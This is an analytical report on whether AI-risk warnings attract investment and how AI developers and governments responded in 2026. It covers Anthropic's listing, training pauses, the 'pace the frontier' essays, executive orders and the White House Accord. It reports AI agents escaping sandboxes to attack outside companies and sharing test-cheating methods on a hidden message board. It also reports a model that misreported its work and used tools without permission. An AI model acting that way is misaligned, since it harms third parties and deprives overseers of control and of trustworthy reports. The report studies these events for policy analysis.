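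Alexander thinks that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that the laboratories discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, and that this makes little sense if they want publicity. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company might well want its chief executive to describe a danger alongside a remedy while keeping its engineers quiet.

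Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares, though he could have been sincere and still chosen a commercially useful moment to repeat them. The evidence doesn't refute Marcus's argument, because a warning can attract money whether or not the person giving it wants that. If anything, it supports the argument, because investors have more reason to believe a warning about AI's power when it comes from an independent expert who gave up a fortune to speak.

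Amodei explains his company's success differently, telling Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). On this account, customers pay for safety and are not attracted by the danger itself. But customers who think AI is dangerous place more value on a reputation for safety, so warnings could still bring Anthropic business, perhaps by drawing it from competitors rather than increasing total spending on AI.

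### Share prices after the September warnings

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of several other companies supported him. AI shares fell on Monday. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%. *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (凤凰网科技, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6%. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet fell only slightly in early trading.

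These falls count against the idea that any alarming statement from an AI company lifts AI shares. They are weaker evidence of how investors react to talk of danger alone, because Amodei had proposed a slowdown, which would reduce chip orders whatever the reason for it. Shares in chip suppliers fell much further than those in the big cloud companies, which fits that explanation. Prices in the previous week would be a better test, because the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest and Hubinger published his estimate that week, before Amodei made his proposal.

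One day of trading is weak evidence. Some chip shares recovered during the session, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. The Japanese investor SoftBank fell by about a tenth, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it was an "ill-advised moment". Anthropic, which made the call, and OpenAI, its closest competitor, were both still private, so neither had a share price that could show the call's effect. Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic at the time.

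### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later, after telling buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages dealt with risks of all kinds. SpaceX, which listed in June, had used about 38 pages. The length doesn't show that Anthropic expected danger to appeal to investors, because companies must disclose their risks when they sell shares, and shareholders may sue if a company leaves one out.

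Anthropic presented danger to investors as a business risk, and offered AI's power and its own reputation for care as the reasons to invest. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company listed a serious accident with any frontier AI system, even a competitor's, as something that could damage its business through public backlash and stricter regulation. Anthropic also argued that AI could change the economy more than electricity or the internet had, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Its founders' letter described a company created largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers.

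Anthropic's share offering was the largest in history. The company set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November. Including private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia, the company raised more than $107 billion. A prominent warning of extinction didn't keep investors away, but the sale doesn't show that the warning attracted them.

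Investors seem to have lowered their valuations of Anthropic for reasons other than the warning in its prospectus. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The press had reported the warning before any of this, so it can't easily explain the later changes, though it may have affected the original figure.

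Some buyers hardly needed an opinion about AI. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Lukas Muehlbauer, of the research firm IPOX, thought other buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

New products and rising sales make it even harder to isolate the effect of warnings. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, and Zvi noted in *AI #192* that growth picked up again after the company released Claude Opus 5.5. A source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors in October that its growth accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In *AI #194*, Zvi listed Anthropic's release of another model, Claude Fable 5.2, and METR's report on the speed of AI research among one November week's stories. Christiano warned that same week of a "material risk" of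 an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

Investment in AI and warnings about it rise together partly because both respond to more capable models. A more capable model attracts more customers and gives researchers more to worry about, so the two would rise together even if no investor had ever read a warning.

If warnings bring in money, most of it probably speeds up AI development. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work.

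### Recruits

Danger attracts some people to AI companies and drives others away. On a 2017 podcast from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Amodei described building up OpenAI's safety team, which had two members and was about to gain a third. Some people took such jobs because they were worried about AI. But Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in October 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too fast.

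Neither case shows the overall effect. People who resign in protest often say so publicly, but an engineer who read a frightening forecast and decided that AI was the most exciting field to work in has little reason to announce it. Pay makes the effect even harder to isolate, since Anthropic's listing was about to make thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper.

### Separating the effect of a warning

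An experiment could separate the effect of forecasting powerful AI from the effect of warning about its dangers. Researchers would randomly assign professional investors to read one of four descriptions of the same AI company: one with a forecast that very powerful AI is close, one with a statement that such AI could be catastrophic, one with both, and one with neither. Comparing the investors' offers would show whether the warning made the forecast more or less attractive. Researchers could do the same with job advertisements and engineers. Investors may take more risks with imaginary money than with their own, but a new product launch would not distort the comparison.

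Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can also compare how its share price and those of other technology companies move in the minutes after an unexpected warning, such as a resignation. Warnings that contain no news about what AI can do would be the most useful. This method would miss the slow persuasion that Marcus describes, which could take years and might matter most before a company has anything to sell. The best evidence of that persuasion would be the notes that Anthropic's first investors wrote when they decided to invest in 2021.

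## When developers hold back after a warning

Most people who warn about AI want developers to slow down, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did, at least in part. If published estimates of danger persuaded them, those estimates may have become less accurate by helping to reduce the danger. But security incidents and alarming test results often came within days of the warnings, so the order of events matters in judging what persuaded the companies.

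| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack the company Hugging Face | Incident |
| Late July | AI employees publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier* | Appeal |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Restraint |
| Week of 7 September | Jacob Coxon resigns; Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10% | Warning, estimate |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Appeal |
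| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Restraint |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses that it has delayed a training run | Restraint |
| 5 November | METR reports that Anthropic's progress has sped up | Estimate |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Restraint, proposal |

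### The summer incidents

In July OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The computers it used should have had no internet access, but the agents found a way to get online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 agents for weeks, and the agents used a hidden message board to share ways of cheating on their tests. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Anthropic's researchers at first took the attack as proof that their own methods were safer. Later that month, though, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies, after it and a testing partner accidentally left them connected to the internet.

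At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Endorsing it required little of them, since the signers were asking for tools that would make a slowdown possible later.

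OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued.

EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company gave two reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under OpenAI's safety rules. If that account is right, an incident and a test result led to the pause. Hubinger's figure can't have contributed, because he published it three weeks later.

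### The week of the resignations

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had worked there on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and before that at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing to build a superintelligence that could end humanity within the decade, and said that neither was acting responsibly.

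Hubinger published his estimate that week, and another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind voiced similar concerns that Thursday. Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown that Saturday, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed that one was needed.

OpenAI had begun to slow down before that week. Altman had talked to White House officials in July about reducing the pace of AI, and the August pause had already happened. The staff may therefore have had less influence on the executives than the order of events suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two other reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly, he wrote, because it was helping to build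 the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack.

The first of these reasons is an estimate of how fast AI is improving, not of its risks, and Amodei could draw on his company's own data for it instead of a survey. The employees' letter influenced at least his wording, since he used its phrase and linked to its website. The resignations may also have affected when he published, or how many other executives joined him, because companies compete hard for researchers and a public departure can make recruiting harder. Drafts showing that he began the essay before 8 September would help settle this.

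Years of earlier warnings may have had a less direct effect by influencing how executives interpreted the Hugging Face attack, even if no particular estimate led to a pause. Amodei admits that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It alarmed him because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who had never read about AI escaping human control might have seen the attack as an ordinary security failure.

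Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

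### OpenAI's second pause and a cancelled model

Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time after several security failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* lists some of them. An agent in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. There had also been unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not quantify it. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

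OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models, in this case because of a test result. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

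Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. That fairly describes much of the decision, because an agent that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base, so it didn't lose everything it had spent. thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its own top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic had not promised to do so, and it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

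### What Anthropic gave up

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei listed what Anthropic had done since the first. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it had moved staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The article doesn't give the number of staff moved. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

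As an experiment, the company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Amodei recommended that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer holding back without an incident prompting it. Amodei said the training delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that Anthropic chose it "proactively". The stated aims were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how well it does what people intend).

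Anthropic's own view of future danger seems to have driven the delay. METR's published report can't have caused it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, ten days before METR published. However, Anthropic already had the internal figures that METR was studying.

Tech Trenches, a critical blog, also points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its other objection is that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models came out ten days before the company's shares began trading.

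Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice that received less attention. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, though they look modest next to the Mythos delay.

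### Faster progress during the slowdown

METR's November report makes it hard to say that Anthropic had slowed overall. Scores on the company's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and, with great uncertainty, attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR also warned that the index covers easy-to-check tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

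News reports contrast this finding with Amodei's call for restraint, which he made while METR was still inside the company. The contrast is a little unfair, because nearly all of the year METR measured came before his essay, and postponing a November training run couldn't affect figures that ended in October. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. Whatever Anthropic postponed, it didn't stop training frontier models when Amodei published the first essay.

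Anthropic also limited what it published in the report because of how rivals might respond. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company had redacted a lot, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The worry about rivals is reasonable, but it also suits the company, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence would have helped a rival.

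### How much time the steps buy

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much delay the policy would produce. He assumes that six more generations of Claude are enough to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing at all happens during each 14-day wait. The policy would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic and still finds the result pitiful.

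Eighty-four days overstates the delay because researchers can keep using the older models while they wait. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before (an invented figure). In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one. The wait delays them by 2.8 days, and six such waits would delay them by about 17.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a far more detailed model and arrives at a similar figure. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would come about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement of pretraining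 would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this last delay, and all the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Nobody has observed these delays, which come from a model, but they show why the number of weeks in an announcement can be misleading. A postponed training run can start with better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier. The time may also be worth more than its length suggests if the company uses it well, and the 18,000 repairs are some evidence that it did. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before much more depends on it.

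How much these steps help depends on how long the safety problems will take to solve. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so only an international agreement could provide the time. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes that companies can build it safely. A six-week delay is a useful start if companies need a year or two of extra work to do so, but it hardly matters if they need ten years.

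Häggström also objects on moral grounds. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts only 14 alone, and Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The two-player game described earlier supports part of Amodei's answer, since holding back alone against a racing rival doesn't prevent the disaster, but it doesn't explain why a developer acting alone could hold back for 14 days and not 30.

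### Ratings that oblige a developer to act

The estimates so far have been opinions that a developer could ignore, but some developers have also tied estimates to rules. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed that companies watch for early signs that AI is greatly speeding up AI research, and pause if those signs appear before certain protections are in place. Under a rule like this, a risk rating has consequences for the developer, who therefore has a reason to get it wrong.

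Suppose a developer has promised to stop training if it estimates at least a 5% chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe. Stopping would cost it $3 billion, and its evidence is so thin that any figure from 3% to 7% is defensible. Estimating 4.9% instead of 5% would therefore save the developer $3 billion, although the danger is almost the same. Staff can get the lower estimate without lying, by choosing an easier test or wording a survey so that colleagues give reassuring answers.

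Without the promise to hold back, the developer would have less reason to understate the risk figure, but a high figure would also do less good. Outside checks can help by making an understated figure more likely to be exposed. If exposure would cost the developer $12 billion in lost business, understating the figure pays only when the chance of exposure is below one in four.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded from its own evidence, including a survey of how staff used its model, that the risk from automated AI research was low enough. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and judged that it did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey provided little information because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR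 found in November. None of this shows that Anthropic deliberately biased its rating, and its conclusion may still be true. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR as questioning the company's methods in a review but affirming that the risk was low.

The same difficulty now affects Anthropic's threshold for research that moves twice as fast because of AI. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, and its confidence interval extends well above it. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up and only that share counts, the estimate falls to about 1.7. A company that preferred to be below the threshold could defend that calculation against Cotra's view that Anthropic is already above it.

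A developer can also change its threshold for holding back. Early in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will train and release frontier models. Earlier versions committed the company not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company dropped this commitment, arguing that following it blindly while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Because the company can change the policy at any time, thezvi reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

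There is a serious case for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for it inside the company, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake. A careful developer that stops while others continue loses its influence over them and may do little to reduce the danger. But if every developer adopts the same exception, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none has to stop. Tech Trenches made this complaint in June about an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

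An exception of this kind also gives developers a financial stake in a second estimate, that of their rivals' progress. A developer that must delay only while it is well ahead can escape the duty by deciding that a rival has caught up. These estimates are even harder for outsiders to check than estimates of risk, because they depend on secret information about two companies instead of one.

Looser rules may lead developers to rate their risks more honestly. If neither rating requires any action, a developer that raises its published rating from "very low" to "low" risks little beyond some embarrassment. Readers then have less reason to suspect that it chose the lower rating to avoid a pause, but also less reason to expect that the higher one will lead to action.

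Companies can also respond to laws that require published safety rules by writing a separate, weaker set of rules to comply with them. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says Anthropic was the first company to do this. Its "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as one submission for California's AI safety law and another "for real". Anthropic may intend to follow the stricter document, but the law would hold it to the weaker one.

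OpenAI's August announcement is counterevidence. The company published an unfavourable preliminary finding about Astra when it could have waited, strengthened its security during the pause, and released Astra in September. So a "Critical" rating can lead to real precautions without preventing a release, and a developer that expects this has less reason to avoid giving one.

### Why companies find it hard to stop together

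A shared pause would answer the complaint that restraint only helps rivals. The public agreement of four company heads on 12 September that the industry should slow down was a step in that direction, because each knew that the others had said it. But it didn't commit any of them to a date. Altman and Brockman complained in OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

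American antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree in detail on a slowdown. In his first essay, as summarized by Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow capability development until safety research catches up. A company can do that by itself, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products may look like a cartel that restricts supply, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

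Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies face less legal risk when they jointly ask for a law or develop common technical standards, although a standard that sets how fast each company may proceed could raise the same legal problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

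OpenAI's November statement relies on standards of this sort. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, the first of which would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures in an essay on 22 November.

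The main measure would be *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure means a better model. Measuring perplexity takes less judgment than rating danger. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer close to a perplexity threshold would therefore have a reason to make its models stronger in ways that don't lower their perplexity.

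Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Under Amodei's proposal, the law would settle these questions. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a model's training or release. Lifland supports giving the government that power but doubts anyone can avoid contested judgments about risk while the science is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. An inspector could in principle check such a cap without deciding how dangerous a model is.

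Even inspection has proved difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but thezvi reports that neither has fully kept the promise, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who see less than employees do can't give either company much assurance that the other has stopped.

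## How governments have responded to warnings

AI companies ask for some things that only governments can provide, such as protection from antitrust law and checks on their rivals. A government warned about AI may order precautions, dismiss the warning, or decide that it should get the technology first. In 2026 the US government did all three, sometimes in the same document.

### The warnings of 2023

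An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No government imposed one. A week after the letter appeared, Britain published a plan to regulate AI lightly, with no new law for the time being.

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in autumn 2023. In April, Rishi Sunak's government had announced a £100 million taskforce, partly to give Britain its own ability to build advanced AI. Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Six days later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. That month he also put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, two months after Hogarth had called in the Financial Times for a slower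 race to "God-like AI".

In a speech on 26 October, Sunak gave his own account of the danger and quoted the extinction statement word for word, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. That he quoted the statement and then hosted a summit on its subject is fairly good evidence that it influenced him. But three of its signatories had already told him about the danger in person, so he may have used its words to express a view he had formed in private. He also had a competitive motive, since he had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation.

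At the Bletchley Park summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included China and the United States, but the declaration did not commit any of them to a specific limit.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share their safety test results. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave Biden more to worry about. Reed did not attribute Biden's concern to anyone's estimate of the risk.

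Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of the taskforce, the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both kept their staff and their role in testing models, so the organisations that governments set up in 2023 outlasted Biden's order.

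### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser". The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of large banks about the model in a meeting at the Treasury. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) attributes its account of the meeting to two unnamed sources.

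Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the concern on Fox News. He said officials were taking every step they could to protect people, including keeping Anthropic's Mythos model from the public until officials had sorted everything out (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). Anthropic had presented that restriction as its own decision, so it is unclear how much the government had to do with it. The Bank of Canada also met with Canada's large banks to discuss the model.

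Few warnings about AI have had such a quick official response, probably because this one concerned software flaws that people could test for and fix. A bank can find and repair a flaw in its own software, but it can do little about a 10% chance of extinction at an unspecified date. About 40 technology companies had access to the model and could check Anthropic's claim themselves, and nobody had to settle an argument about superintelligence first.

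The meeting had other causes besides the published warning. Officials could hardly have called it for the day of the launch without advance notice, and Anthropic said it had been in continuing talks with the government about the model. The meeting was also easy to arrange because most of the bank chiefs were in Washington on other business. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, points to a more specific fear, that an attack could stop banks from sending money.

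Officials gave urgent warnings but were less thorough in acting on them. The Federal Reserve went without access to Mythos for at least three months after warning the banks, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Other institutions used that time to start repairing their systems.

### An executive order, cancelled and then signed

Before April, the Trump administration had treated rules for frontier AI mostly as an obstacle. In February, a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the letter.

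In March the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's aims as protecting children, keeping electricity prices down, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, and does not include preventing catastrophe among them.

By May the same White House had drafted an order that would give the government up to 90 days with the most capable models before developers shared them with other partners. Trump called off the signing ceremony after officials had invited the heads of AI companies to attend. On 21 May he said he did not want to endanger the American lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

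Trump signed an AI executive order on 2 June that was nearly identical to the one previously shelved (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The new order shortened the 90-day period to 30 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, combines precaution with competition. In its first section, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation but also recognises "new national security considerations". The National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, and developers may then choose to give the government early access. Under another clause, this part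 of the order cannot be read as permitting compulsory licensing. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

The order closely matches the April alarm, though it doesn't mention Mythos. Its secret tests cover only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, which rarely leads on AI, has to set up a clearing house for software flaws and help design the early-access scheme. That makes sense if Bessent was the official most worried about the model. The order doesn't address extinction or AI escaping human control, although people had been warning the government about both for years.

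Outsiders can't tell how well the scheme works. Officials met the main developers again in August, but the resulting rules stayed secret, according to Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish the rules, arguing that Congress needed to see them before writing a law (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford thought the administration was in effect already requiring approval before release (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). If they are right, the voluntary scheme turned into something like a licence in six months, without any change in the order.

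### The White House Accord

The employees and executives who issued warnings in September 2026 wanted more than the June order covered. Amodei had asked for limits on the pace of the whole industry, with help from governments. He met Trump alone on 28 September, according to Barmann (2026), in *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch*. The next day Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and that day he ordered the executive branch to use it.)

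IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the document, in which the companies agree to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as people intend, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems. Each company gives an internal team the power to check the controls, has an independent auditor or evaluator assess them, and has an independent board committee oversee the process. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

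The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing.

The accord overlaps with Amodei's proposal only on outside scrutiny, and even there Amodei wanted evaluators to have access much like an employee's. The accord sets no limit on how fast or how far a company may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the same event Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and predicted that there would probably be no second place. That belief makes restraint harder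 to sustain in the two-player game described earlier.

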